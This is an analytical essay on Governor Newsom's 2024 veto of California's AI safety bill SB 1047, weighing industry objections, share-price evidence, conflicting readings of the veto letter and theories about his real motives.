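A cautious company might have stopped publishing its largest models even if it would probably have won in court. Tests can miss problems, a jury would judge the company's precautions after a disaster, and Meta earned nothing directly from most downloads of Llama. Newsom had mentioned this "chilling effect" at Dreamforce. It is a reasonable worry, but nobody could measure it because the bill never became law.

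### Innovation, jobs and the threat to leave California

Open models mattered most to researchers and small developers, while companies and trade groups talked more about growth. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called his intentions laudable but predicted that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, said the bill would "hamstring innovation". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had warned in a letter that it would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024).

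The warning that companies would leave California is the weakest of these arguments. The bill covered any company that did business in the state, so OpenAI would still have had to comply after moving to Texas unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, was more careful. In a statement on its website, its chief executive, Ahmad Thomas, applauded the veto but said that the group was "fully aligned with the aims" of the bill. He worried about "unnecessary burdens" for companies working on medicine, disaster prevention or climate change. Very few such companies would ever train a $100 million model, so most would have had no duties under the bill. They could still have suffered indirectly if the developers of large models had raised prices, delayed releases or stopped publishing weights.

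The veto pleased groups whose interests usually differ. Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", to dominate, and Google, Meta and OpenAI thanked him too. Alexander enjoyed this because some opponents had described SB 1047 as a plot by the largest AI companies to burden their smaller rivals. Three such companies opposed the bill, which makes the plot hard to believe, although it doesn't prove that the bill would have been harmless to startups.

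Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, called the veto "the right move for California, and for America more broadly". He thought the bill's size thresholds were already becoming outdated because they would not have covered OpenAI's new o1 model. The companies gave little evidence for their forecasts of lost growth and jobs, and two of the bill's supporters thought they had found a way to check those forecasts.

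### What share prices can tell us

If investors believed that SB 1047 would badly damage the AI industry, AI share prices should have been lower while Newsom might still sign it and risen when he vetoed it. Mowshowitz and Alexander looked for that rise and did not find it.

Newsom announced the veto on a Sunday, so the first trading day after it was Monday 30 September. Alexander looked at shares in Nvidia and TSMC, which design and make AI chips, and in Alphabet and Microsoft. The four rose by about 0.5 percent on average, as did the NASDAQ, an index dominated by technology companies. Nvidia did slightly worse than the index.

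Alexander used prediction markets to answer the objection that investors had already expected the veto. People bet on events in these markets, and the prices can be read as probabilities. On the day before the veto, prices implied about a 33 percent chance that SB 1047 would become law. Investors who agreed would already have priced in a third of the expected damage, and the veto should have reversed that loss.

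Let *V* be a company's value without the law, *D* the fraction of that value that the law would destroy, and *p* the chance that the law takes effect. The company should be worth *V*(1 − *pD*) before the decision and *V* after the veto. The expected rise is therefore *pD* / (1 − *pD*), which is close to *pD* when the damage is small. If SB 1047 would have destroyed 10 percent of the value of AI companies and had a one-third chance of taking effect, their shares should have risen by about 3.4 percent more than the market. In fact, their shares and the market both rose by about 0.5 percent.

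Mowshowitz made a similar argument in thezvi, but with a different number. He reported that the chance on Polymarket, a betting site, fell from 46 to 20 percent on 17 September, the day of Newsom's "chilling effect" remark. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they are for dates eleven days apart. The odds could have recovered from 20 to 33 percent in between, or Alexander may have used a different market. Using both shows how much the answer depends on the odds:

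| Value that the law would have destroyed | Expected rise on the veto, from 33% | Expected rise on the veto, from 20% | Expected rise on 17 September, from 46% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 11% | 6.4% | 9.0% |

Mowshowitz saw no substantial price movement on 17 September either. This partly answers people like Ball, who thought that the veto had been obvious to anyone paying attention since the Dreamforce remark and that the betting markets were wrong. If Ball was right, investors should have reacted to the remark itself. Mowshowitz also asked why people who were so certain had not bet on the veto and collected "the Free Money". Ball suggested that there was too little trading, which may explain this, since a small betting market can stay wrong for a while.

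This test cannot detect small effects, because large technology shares often move a percentage point more or less than the index on days with no particular news. A gap of one point on the day of the veto would correspond to damage of about 3 percent of a company's value at Alexander's odds and 5 percent at Mowshowitz's lower figure. For a company worth $3 trillion, 3 percent is $90 billion, so the test could miss a very large loss. Monday's prices were also harder to interpret than usual. Mowshowitz noted fears about Spruce Pine, a North Carolina town that supplies quartz to the semiconductor industry, and bad news for chipmakers could have hidden a small rise.

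Newsom had promised to work on legislation in the next session, so investors may also have expected a similar bill a year later. If they did, the veto removed only part of the threat, and share prices could have stayed flat even if SB 1047 would have been fairly harmful.

The choice of companies in the test is a bigger problem. Ng and Andreessen Horowitz were worried about startups, which have no public share price, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed either. Alexander replied that Nvidia sells chips to startups, so harm to them should lower its share price. But the effect would be proportional to how much startups buy, and Nvidia has customers all over the world, so it could lose many small ones in California without a visible effect in one day. Mowshowitz argued more broadly that any large slowdown in AI progress would hurt Nvidia, which is more convincing because it does not depend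 on who the customers are.

Alexander also argued that Californian law can move share prices when it really threatens a business. He cited a 35 percent rise in Uber's shares after California voters approved a measure that let it keep treating its drivers as contractors. But that measure concerned Uber's main cost in one of its largest markets, and the vote coincided with the 2020 presidential election, which moved the whole stock market. SB 1047 would have required tests, paperwork and audits from companies that were already doing some of this voluntarily.

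Mowshowitz concluded that the prices were "incompatible" with a substantial effect on the AI industry in general. That goes a little too far, given the noise in the prices, but the test is strong evidence against the most dramatic predictions. A law that would cripple American AI should have cost Nvidia's shareholders far more than 3 percent, and they would have had good reason to welcome the veto on 30 September. The test is much less relevant to Lee's worry about open models. Meta gives Llama away, and Mowshowitz suspected that some of its shareholders would have been pleased if the company stopped. Losing the next large open model would mostly have hurt researchers and programmers who got it for free, and share prices would not have reflected their loss.

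## Did the veto message say the bill went too far or not far enough?

People disagreed about what Newsom's veto letter said and about whether he meant it. In one paragraph, Newsom faulted SB 1047 for leaving out smaller, specialised models that might become as dangerous as the large ones. In the next, he faulted it for holding large systems to strict standards even when they performed "the most basic functions". Readers could conclude that he found the bill too weak or too strong, depending on which criticism they remembered.

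The paragraph about small models is hard to interpret even on its own. Newsom ended it by warning of "the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public, but he didn't make clear what would curtail it. He presumably meant the bill, in which case he criticized it in a single sentence both for being too narrow and for potentially holding back innovation.

### How reporters and lawyers summarised the letter

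*Newsom vetoes AI bill* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted part of an early Wall Street Journal report. In that report, an unnamed person who knew Newsom's thinking said he rejected the bill because it applied only to the biggest and most expensive models and left the rest unregulated. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), published in Fortune, reported nearly the opposite, that Newsom thought the bill was "too broad". It quoted his remark about basic functions but left out what he said about smaller models.

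The two accounts also differed on what Newsom wanted from the next bill. The Journal's source expected him to want a framework that covered models of every size. Brice wrote that Newsom had called for a bill that "focuses only on AI deployed in high-risk environments" and used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. In the letter, Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored these factors, but he did not ask for a law limited to them.

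Reuters published both versions. *California's Gov. Newsom vetoes controversial AI safety bill, WSJ reports* (Dugar, 2024) repeats the Journal's explanation that the bill left other models unregulated, while *California governor vetoes contentious AI safety bill* (Reuters, 2024) opens with the objection about basic functions. Headlines elsewhere also gave opposite reasons. The hardware site APH Networks reposted a PC Mag report as *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill for Only Targeting Large Models*, while the legal news site JURIST ran *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*. JURIST then reported in its opening sentence that Newsom had found the bill "insufficiently broad", and in the next paragraph that he had found it "overly sweeping". This apparent contradiction is a fairly faithful summary of the letter.

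Newsom's own staff added to the confusion. The California Governor's Office wrote in its press release that the bill "falls short of providing a flexible, comprehensive solution", which suggests that it did too little. But the only passage the office quoted from the veto message was the one about basic functions, which suggests that the bill did too much. The press release may be why so many people repeated that passage, including Axios and, on the legal site Lawfare, Gluck. KQED instead told its audience about the bill's "limited focus" on the largest models. Anyone who relied on Axios or KQED alone would have heard only one of the objections.

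The Los Angeles Times reported Newsom's objections that the bill went too far and that it did not go far enough, in succession. So did NPR, whose story Michigan Public carried. Newsom had written about the size of models, but NPR paraphrased him as worrying about "smaller upstarts", which usually means companies. PC Mag made the same mistake more plainly, writing about "companies that have reached a certain size". The difference matters because a very large company can train a small model, and SB 1047 would have placed no duties on Google or Meta for a model below its thresholds.

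Lawyers mostly interpreted the veto message as an objection that the bill went too far. *Governor Newsom Vetoes California AI Safety Bill and Announces New AI Initiatives* (Acheson, Chou and Epstein, 2024), a client note from the law firm Nelson Mullins, said that the bill would have applied equally to customer service chatbots and to systems used in healthcare or criminal justice. This captures Newsom's complaint well but misdescribes the bill. The duties would have fallen only on whoever had trained the underlying model, and only if it was expensive enough to train, so a shop using a chatbot or a hospital using a diagnostic tool would have had none.

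Senator Scott Wiener thought the veto message itself was inconsistent. In a statement from his office, he described its criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" and "that the risks are urgent but we must move with caution". The claims in the second pair don't really conflict, since people often have to be careful in a hurry, but his complaint about the first pair is more serious.

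### Pelosi thanks Newsom

Two AI researchers found the letter hard to reconcile with former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's thanks to Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics to dominate. Arthur Conmy, who worked at Google DeepMind, summarised the exchange as Newsom calling for small models and companies to be regulated, and Pelosi thanking him for not regulating them. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Newsom had described the exemption for small models as a flaw, although the bill's drafters had intended it as a rough way of exempting small companies. Whatever one thought of the bill, he wrote, California's Democrats did not seem to be trying very hard to coordinate or to "show there was some principle here". Both posts appear in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

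In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalled that opponents had feared the bill would hurt innovation if it reached smaller models, and had demanded guarantees that it would apply only to companies that could afford to comply. Supporters gladly gave those guarantees. The exemption for smaller models that Newsom criticised was therefore partly a concession to people who shared Pelosi's worry.

Conmy's joke is slightly unfair to both politicians. Newsom never mentioned small companies, and Pelosi was thanking him for the veto itself, not his reasons for it, and the veto did leave small developers without new duties. Mowshowitz went further and wrote that the bill would not have affected small entrepreneurs or academics "in any way at all", which is too strong because many of them depended on open models. Still, Pelosi probably did not welcome Newsom's warning that small models were going unregulated.

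Another ally, Representative Zoe Lofgren, also praised the veto for reasons that Newsom had not given. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) calls SB 1047 "over-restrictive" in its headline. In the release, Lofgren agreed with Newsom that regulation needed an empirical basis, but argued that the federal government should handle the matter, whereas Newsom had left room for a California-only law.

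### Size as the wrong trigger

Newsom's two objections are consistent if he believed that an AI system's danger depends on where and how people deploy it. The letter supports this reading, because its key question was whether to regulate AI systems by their size or by their actual risk. The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* summarised his position in roughly these terms.

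The Wall Street Journal moved towards this interpretation too. In a later version of its story, which Mowshowitz quoted, the reporters added that the bill ignored whether models were deployed in high-risk situations. They explained that smaller models sometimes handle critical decisions involving electrical grids or medical records, while bigger ones sometimes do low-risk work such as customer service. With those examples, the disagreement between Newsom and the bill looks like this:

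| | Low-risk use, such as customer service | High-risk use, such as running an electrical grid |
|---|---|---|
| Model above the bill's thresholds | SB 1047 applies, but a deployment rule would not | Both apply |
| Model below the bill's thresholds | Neither applies | A deployment rule would apply, but SB 1047 does not |

Newsom's complaint about basic functions applies to the large model in customer service, and his complaint about false security applies to the small model running the grid. The two complaints are consistent, because a rule can be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. If a state required brake tests only for red cars, it would waste the time of careful people with red cars and miss every blue car with bad brakes.

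On this interpretation, Wiener's complaint is much weaker, because "too far" and "not far enough" describe how the bill treated different systems. Newsom would have been objecting to model-based regulation itself, so neither raising nor lowering the threshold would have satisfied him.

### Timothy Lee's computer chips

The day after the veto, Timothy Lee wrote in Understanding AI the fullest defence of regulating AI according to how it is deployed. He thought Wiener should have regulated AI systems, the finished products that companies build from models, rather than the models themselves.

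Lee imagines that policymakers in 1984 have begun to worry about computer chips. They predict that terrorists will use chips to detonate bombs remotely and that voyeurs will hide tiny digital cameras in locker rooms. Chips might also make possible new nuisances such as spam and hacking. A far-sighted legislator therefore proposes that companies like Intel and Motorola test every new chip before they ship it and certify that they have taken reasonable care not to produce a chip that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", a phrase Lee took from SB 1047.

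Lee objects to this imaginary law because "safety is not a property of computer chips". The same image sensor can go into an ordinary smartphone or a peeping tom's spy camera, and the chipmaker cannot tell which by testing the sensor. Whether a chip is dangerous depends on the device around it and how the device's owner uses it.

Lee thought the same was true of AI. He wrote that nobody ships a bare model to consumers, because someone first has to combine it with other components to make a product such as a chatbot, a medical diagnostic tool or a self-driving car. A regulator would need to know whether the product could act in the physical world, who its customers were and whether a human checked its decisions. The model's creator often can't know any of this, so Lee considered it unreasonable to expect the creator to anticipate and prevent every harmful use.

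Lee accepted that rules for finished systems could easily be stricter than SB 1047, which he described as light-touch in some ways because it let companies decide for themselves which harms to test for. He thought the question of whether a model is dangerous was "simply too vague to produce a meaningful answer", and he wanted policymakers to ask narrower ones, such as whether to tighten the rules for self-driving cars, whether to allow apps that make fake nude images of real people, and whether AI hiring tools discriminate by race.

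Lee's examples are good, but none is about the harms in SB 1047. A regulator could answer all of his questions well and still not know whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. The claim that nobody ships a bare model to consumers is less reassuring than it sounds, because Meta did that with Llama. Ordinary consumers rarely download model weights, but a capable attacker could.

The analogy also depends on how much a model resembles a chip. A model may have learned something close to bomb-making instructions in training, whereas an image sensor contains none. A reader commenting on Lee's article agreed that regulating systems would be enough if AI could only be as dangerous as computer chips. But if AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, the reader wrote, its components should be regulated "more like fissile material". Governments control sales of enriched uranium, for example,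 before the buyer has built anything with it.

### Would a terrorist obey the rules for deployers?

Mowshowitz went through Newsom's letter line by line and rejected its remark about basic functions. The bill "does not restrict functions at all", he wrote. He said it required developers only to determine whether a model was safe to release, and once they had determined that it was, people could use it for whatever they liked. He argued that regulating by function would burden basic functions far more, because each use would need its own rules. He exaggerated a little in saying that a developer would be "in the clear" after release, since the bill also required yearly audits and reports of safety incidents. But he was right that it would not have imposed separate requirements for using a large model to write emails or answer customers.

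His larger argument was that a deployment rule fails for catastrophic risks, for several reasons:

- A sufficiently capable general model can quickly be put to any use, so classifying it by its intended use tells a regulator little about what people will do with it.
- Because nobody can recall published weights, the state would have only a law against misuse, which would not deter hackers, terrorists or rival governments.
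- A future model that was smarter than people might act on its own, and then there would be no human deployer to regulate.

He concluded that the ability to cause a catastrophe is a property of the model after all, and that only the model's developer can prevent a catastrophe without intruding massively on everyone else's lives.

Alexander reached much the same conclusion from a friendlier starting point. One of his sources had suggested that Newsom might have meant "don't regulate the models, regulate the end applications". Alexander illustrated this with an imaginary firm, LegalCo, that adapts OpenAI's model for paralegal work and takes on most of the responsibility for safety. That seems sensible for legal work, but Alexander then imagined al-Qaeda fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models for terrorism. The state would have to leave Meta alone and regulate al-Qaeda, and he asked whether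 we could be sure al-Qaeda would comply with California regulations.

The joke shows that "high-risk" can mean two different things. When the Wall Street Journal mentioned electrical grids, it meant that a utility might rely on a model for an important decision and the model might get it wrong. When Wiener talked about grids, he meant that someone might use a model to attack one. A deployment rule suits the utility, which is identifiable, regulated and strongly motivated to avoid a blackout, but not the attacker, who may need only a chatbot that answers technical questions. Under Newsom's criteria, answering questions would normally count as one of "the most basic functions".

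Someone who shares Lee's view could partly answer this by pointing out that OpenAI both trains its models and runs ChatGPT, so a rule for finished systems could require ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with weapons and to watch for suspicious users. The choice between regulating models and regulating systems matters much less when the same company controls both, and it matters most for open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. SB 1047 had a gap there too, since al-Qaeda could have used a model from a foreign developer that did no business in California. But a law can reduce a risk without eliminating it, and a testing requirement for Meta would be easier to enforce than rules on how al-Qaeda uses a model.

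### What the deployment reading leaves unexplained

The interpretation that Newsom wanted to regulate AI according to how it is deployed explains why he objected, in the same letter, that the bill left out small models and that it covered basic functions. It also explains his references to high-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data. It explains some of his other remarks less well.

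Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might "emerge as equally or even more dangerous", which sounds like a claim about what the models can do rather than where people deploy them. Ashwinee Panda, an AI researcher, called this part of the letter prescient because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs and it picks up many of the same abilities. Panda expected dangerous capabilities to start appearing in small models as more people copied the method. A distilled model could be cheap enough to fall outside SB 1047.

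If that was Newsom's worry, the remedy would be to regulate models by their capabilities, not their uses. That approach is closer to SB 1047 than he acknowledged. The bill used cost and computation to decide which developers had to test their models, and the test results would have helped to show how dangerous a model was. A simple filter of this kind is hard to avoid, because a regulator who wanted to cover only dangerous models would otherwise have to test every model to find them. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued that singling out the most expensive models also keeps barriers low for startups. Mowshowitz asked how Newsom could want to restrict uses and not want "to find out what models are capable of".

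The study of frontier models that Newsom announced that day was also an odd choice if deployment, rather than size, should determine which models are regulated. He also called for safety protocols, the main thing SB 1047 would have required of developers. A year later, his office praised SB 53 for putting guardrails on "the development of frontier artificial intelligence models", which is the language of model-based regulation.

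The deployment reading also doesn't explain why a bill that covered too few models was worse than no bill. The state could have started with the largest models and added others later, as Michael Cohen, another supporter, suggested in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. Newsom's answer was that the bill could create a "false sense of security", meaning that people might stop worrying about everything it left out. This can happen, but he offered no evidence that it would happen here, and the same objection applies to nearly any law that deals with one part of a problem, including SB 896, which he signed on the day of the veto.

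## Were the stated reasons Newsom's real ones?

Some of the bill's best-known supporters did not think Newsom meant what he wrote in his letter, so they saw no point in looking for a consistent principle in it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he did not "buy for a second" that Newsom had found SB 1047 insufficiently comprehensive. Scott Alexander doubted that anyone in the world held that opinion. Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California believed it was the governor's real reason, and Michael Cohen said he would like to hear anyone claim that Newsom was being honest.

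People who thought Newsom's stated reasons were a pretext often treated three separate claims as one. One is that he did not believe what he wrote. A weaker claim is that his letter left out other reasons that mattered to him. The strongest is that a particular unstated motive, such as a donor's wishes, determined his decision. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, Newsom might have believed that SB 1047 missed dangerous small models, left his other worries out of the letter, and ignored his donors' wishes.

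In a single post, Piper rejected Newsom's stated reason and blamed lobbyists who had pressed him for a veto. Mowshowitz was more careful, and thought the veto came from one or more of three things: worry about the bill's effect on industry, successful lobbying, and a calculation about running for president. He accepted that Newsom might really have expected the bill to do harm. He also thought Newsom's preference for regulating how AI is used was wrong but not absurd, and accused him of insincerity mainly over his complaint about small models.

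### Would Newsom have signed a stricter bill?

Mowshowitz's main argument was that if Newsom had really objected to the bill covering too few models, a lower size threshold should have made him more likely to sign it. Mowshowitz thought it would have made him less likely to do so. Piper agreed that Newsom would also have vetoed a more comprehensive bill. Transformer called Newsom's apparent wish for broader legislation "nonsensical" because such a bill had even less chance of passing.

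A lower threshold would almost certainly not have saved the bill, because it would have covered more companies and given the opposition more allies. So the bill's narrow scope cannot have been enough on its own to cause the veto.

But the argument does not show that Newsom was insincere. Someone who turns down a flat because it is small and expensive is not lying about the size, even though a larger flat at a higher rent might suit them less. Similarly, if Newsom objected to size thresholds as such, he would have liked a lower one even less.

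A better test would be a bill that followed Newsom's own principle and regulated AI in a dangerous setting, whatever the size of the model. A bill on driverless trucks comes close, since a driverless truck on a public highway is a fairly clear case of AI in a high-risk environment. *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that the Teamsters union wanted a law requiring a human operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Newsom vetoed one version in 2023 and announced his veto of another the day before he vetoed SB 1047. He explained the second veto by writing that California had to balance its worker protections with its position as a leader in innovation.

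The truck bill is an imperfect comparison, because it was also about drivers' jobs and the state was already drafting its own rules for testing driverless trucks. Newsom had also signed more than a dozen bills on particular uses of AI that month. Still, the two vetoes suggest that his concern for innovation was more consistent than his preference for one kind of regulation over another.

Alexander added that nobody supported the letter's argument about small models, since both camps had accepted the bill's exemption for them. This exaggerates a little, as Ashwinee Panda had praised the argument. That it had so little support could also suggest Newsom meant it, because a politician who invents a reason would normally choose one that somebody likes. Alexander answered that Newsom wanted to look tough on AI while rejecting the bill, and a complaint that it did too little would have served that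 purpose even if it convinced nobody.

### The worry that Newsom left out

At Dreamforce, twelve days before the veto, Newsom worried that SB 1047 would have a chilling effect, especially on open source. In his veto letter, he instead objected that the bill didn't cover smaller models. Mowshowitz thought this was a familiar trick. He wrote that when powerful people have reasons that would sound bad aloud, they make up one they have never mentioned before, often by reversing an earlier concern.

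The two worries are compatible, because a law could deter a company from publishing a large open model and also fail to cover a dangerous small one built by somebody else. But if the veto letter gave all of Newsom's reasons, it is hard to explain why it didn't mention open source, because the bill had not changed since he raised the issue at Dreamforce.

Newsom had given Marc Benioff another reason that month, which Politico's Jeremy White and Lara Korte quoted in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. He said that California dominated AI and that "signing the wrong bills over the course of a few years" could seriously damage its competitiveness. This concern about the combined effect of many laws would count against SB 1047 even if the bill were well designed, because each new law adds to the total. Newsom had just signed many other AI bills, so he might well have felt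 that the state had done enough for one year.

Newsom is open about his concern for innovation in the veto letter. He starts with California's leading AI companies and warns twice about the consequences of getting regulation wrong. He leaves out open source and the cumulative burden of regulation, which he raised in public remarks, so the letter was incomplete. That is a minor criticism, because a veto letter is a short public document and a governor has little reason to list every consideration in it.

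### What his office did not ask for

Cohen pointed out that Newsom could have contacted Wiener's office at any time to say that the bill did not go far enough. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while he could still change the bill.

The truck bill strengthens this complaint. Newsom wrote in his veto message on that bill that he had offered several amendments, which its backers did not accept. His office was evidently willing to negotiate over AI bills when it knew what it wanted. But both accounts are one-sided, since each man is the source for his own.

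If the small-model objection had been important to Newsom for months, it is odd that nobody told Wiener about it. Newsom may not have made up his mind. The Los Angeles Times reported that he stood backstage at the Salesforce conference and listened to two AI leaders argue about whether he should sign. He recalled hearing "absolutely" and "absolutely not", back and forth. If he was still undecided in mid-September, he could not have told Wiener in June which amendment would win him over.

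Newsom also told the paper that on a bill like this one "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. If he meant it, he was still open to argument a few days before the veto, which makes it less likely that he had promised donors a veto long before. He was also admitting that access mattered, since few Californians could expect to be on such a call. Newsom did not say who had called him, and his remark may have been partly a joke.

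The veto letter presents a principle about what kinds of AI the state should regulate. Someone who held that principle firmly would have had little trouble rejecting SB 1047 in August, because the final bill still used size thresholds. If Newsom's indecision was genuine, he may have believed the principle but settled on it late, once he needed to explain a decision he had found difficult.

### Did he hide the veto behind a football game?

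Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, wrote of the veto that Newsom had "probably timed it to be during the 49ers game", when the public was paying the least attention. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond asked him why he was so cynical, and Ball answered that politicians' tactical behaviour is different from other people's. Hammond replied that Ball had called it cynical to take Newsom's wish for industry-wide regulation at face value, and was now theorising from his armchair that the governor had used a game to distract people.

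The timing is consistent with Ball's theory but gives it only limited support. Brice's report for Fortune is time-stamped 6:26 p.m. Eastern, or 3:26 p.m. in California, so the news was out by the middle of a Sunday afternoon. But professional football teams play on most Sundays in the autumn. Newsom also faced a deadline the next day and was working through other bills that weekend, so he would have had difficulty finding a time that nobody considered suspicious.

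Newsom's other actions that day make little sense if he wanted the veto to go unnoticed. His office issued a press release naming three prominent academics as advisers, and an unnamed person familiar with his thinking explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. The only evidence that he timed the veto for the game is that the two coincided, though he may have preferred a Sunday to a busy weekday, as politicians with awkward news often do.

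Mowshowitz repeated Ball's suggestion and added a motive, that the bill was very popular and Newsom did not want people to know he had vetoed it. Several polls support the claim that the bill was popular. The first widely quoted one came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants more AI regulation. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported 59 percent of California voters in favour and 20 percent against. In the detailed results, another 22 percent were not sure (AIPI, 2024). Democrats favoured the bill by 71 to 10, Republicans by only 44 to 33.

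Opponents thought the wording was biased, so AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Ball. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the main question described the bill as requiring safety protocols, audits and certification, creating a state board and letting the attorney general sue. It then summarised both sides' arguments, including the fear that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. The poll surveyed 1,018 likely voters through online panels on 13 and 14 September 2024, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Support was 62 percent and opposition 25 percent, so the new wording had made very little difference to the gap.

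This was an unusually fair way to settle an argument about a poll, and it should have ended the suspicion that AIPI got its earlier majority by asking a slanted question. But other questions in the same survey suggest that people's opinions were not very firm. The supporters' lead was 37 points on the first question. It was 26 points (54 to 28 percent) when the survey gave more arguments from each side, and 15 points (48 to 33 percent) when it named prominent people and groups in each camp.

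Surveys by interested parties varied much more. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, also cited a California poll with 77 percent in favour. Opponents released a survey in August that found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against, but they had first told respondents that burdensome regulations might drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The range in support, from 28 to 77 percent within a year, suggests that many respondents had not thought much about the bill before being asked.

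AIPI acknowledged that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics", and Mowshowitz agreed that this objection was still "highly valid". AI's low salience weakens his explanation of the timing. Voters who have barely heard of a bill are unlikely to punish a governor for vetoing it, so Newsom had less reason to hide. But it also makes the lobbying theories more plausible. If most voters will forget a decision and a few wealthy people certainly won't, a politician has a reason to care more about the wealthy people.

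### The industry's importance to California

Concern for the AI industry has the best evidence of any motive that commentators proposed, because Newsom talked about it openly. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that he had warned for months against laws that would restrict innovation. Jim Wunderman leads the Bay Area Council, a business coalition that includes large technology companies. He told Politico that Newsom was trying to push AI forward and that the bill "would have put the brakes on it".

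The veto also had a financial side. California depends heavily on income tax from rich residents, and the technology industry's booms and busts had helped turn an enormous budget surplus into a deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, described Newsom as "actually quite risk-averse" and thought he was unlikely to sign a bill that faced so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry behind the biggest swings in tax revenue.

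People who knew Newsom traced his attitude to long before SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times reported that he once owned a wine shop, and that a city rule requiring him to install a mop sink on a carpeted floor helped get him interested in government. In 2013 he published *Citizenville*, a book about how governments could use technology better. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation and often disagrees with him on these issues, said that "his favorite word is 'innovation'". She meant this as a criticism, but it supports the view that his belief is sincere.

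If this concern decided the veto, "pretext" is a rather strong word for the letter. Protecting an industry that employs many Californians and helps pay for public services is a respectable reason for a veto, whether or not SB 1047 would have harmed the industry. Newsom could fairly be blamed for giving his other objections more space in the letter.

### Donors and friends

A more serious accusation was that Newsom was serving wealthy allies. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, called the veto the result of a "tech industry pressure campaign". An opinion piece in The Guardian, reposted by the bill's co-sponsor Encode, described a moral gulf between Silicon Valley and Main Street and concluded that the veto showed Newsom valued Silicon Valley more.

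Ron Conway, a technology investor long influential in San Francisco politics, comes up most often in these accounts. The Los Angeles Times named him among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against removal in the 2021 recall election. The others included Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. Alexander put Conway's contribution at $200,000 and said he helped organise the industry against the recall.

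Politico reported that Conway and the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had fought SB 1047. It also reported that opponents had hired expensive lobbying firms, some of whose leading figures had ties to Newsom. Transformer identified one of the lobbyists as Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant hired by Andreessen Horowitz. After the veto, Conway promised to work with Newsom on a responsible framework for AI, Tan said he was grateful, and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman praised the governor's leadership.

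All this shows that people with access to Newsom wanted a veto, but not that they changed his mind. The contributions against the recall came three years before the veto, and the donors could have had many reasons for making them. The thanks came after the veto and could have been simple courtesy from people who liked it.

Conway is also a weaker example than he seems. Politico noted that he had supported Wiener as well as Newsom. According to Transformer, he owned stakes in both OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Anthropic, which had cautiously favoured it. His investments therefore do not explain his position very well, and Alexander admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway cared so much. Newsom's friendship with Benioff, who is godfather to his oldest child, is even weaker evidence, since neither newspaper reported that Benioff had asked for a veto.

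The lobbying figures are too broad to show whether Newsom's stated reasons were his real ones. The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in Sacramento from January to June 2024. That total covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, and it included lobbying of legislators and state agencies as well as the governor's office. It excludes any lobbying while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision, because the legislature passed it after June.

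Newsom was also under pressure to sign the bill. SiliconANGLE listed Hollywood actors alongside technology companies and venture capitalists among the people lobbying him, and any Democratic governor of California has reason to want Hollywood's support. He had also gone against the technology industry before. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, although trade groups representing Meta and Google opposed it. In 2022 he signed a law on children's online privacy, and when the trade group NetChoice sued to block it, he complained directly to technology executives. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, one of the groups that fought SB 976, said there were "plenty of issues" on which the industry wished Newsom had decided differently.

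These examples rule out the simplest version of the theory, that Newsom always does what the technology industry wants. They do not prove that he would have resisted Conway over SB 1047, because child safety is an easier cause for a politician than catastrophic risk.

Much of the detail in the story about donors comes from Alexander, who said he was relaying what anonymous supporters of the bill had told him. They may have known a great deal about the campaign, but they had just lost it and were not present when Newsom decided. Alexander's essay is also partly satire, so some of its remarks about the governor are jokes. The donor theory is plausible but unproven, because the public evidence includes no record of what Conway said to Newsom or what Newsom's staff advised, and no account from anyone present when he made the decision.

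### The White House and the Pelosi–Wiener rivalry

Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, connected the donors to Newsom's national ambitions. She told Politico that it would be "a scary thing" for anyone considering a presidential run in the next four to eight years to anger so many technology donors. She described an incentive and did not claim to know what Newsom was thinking.

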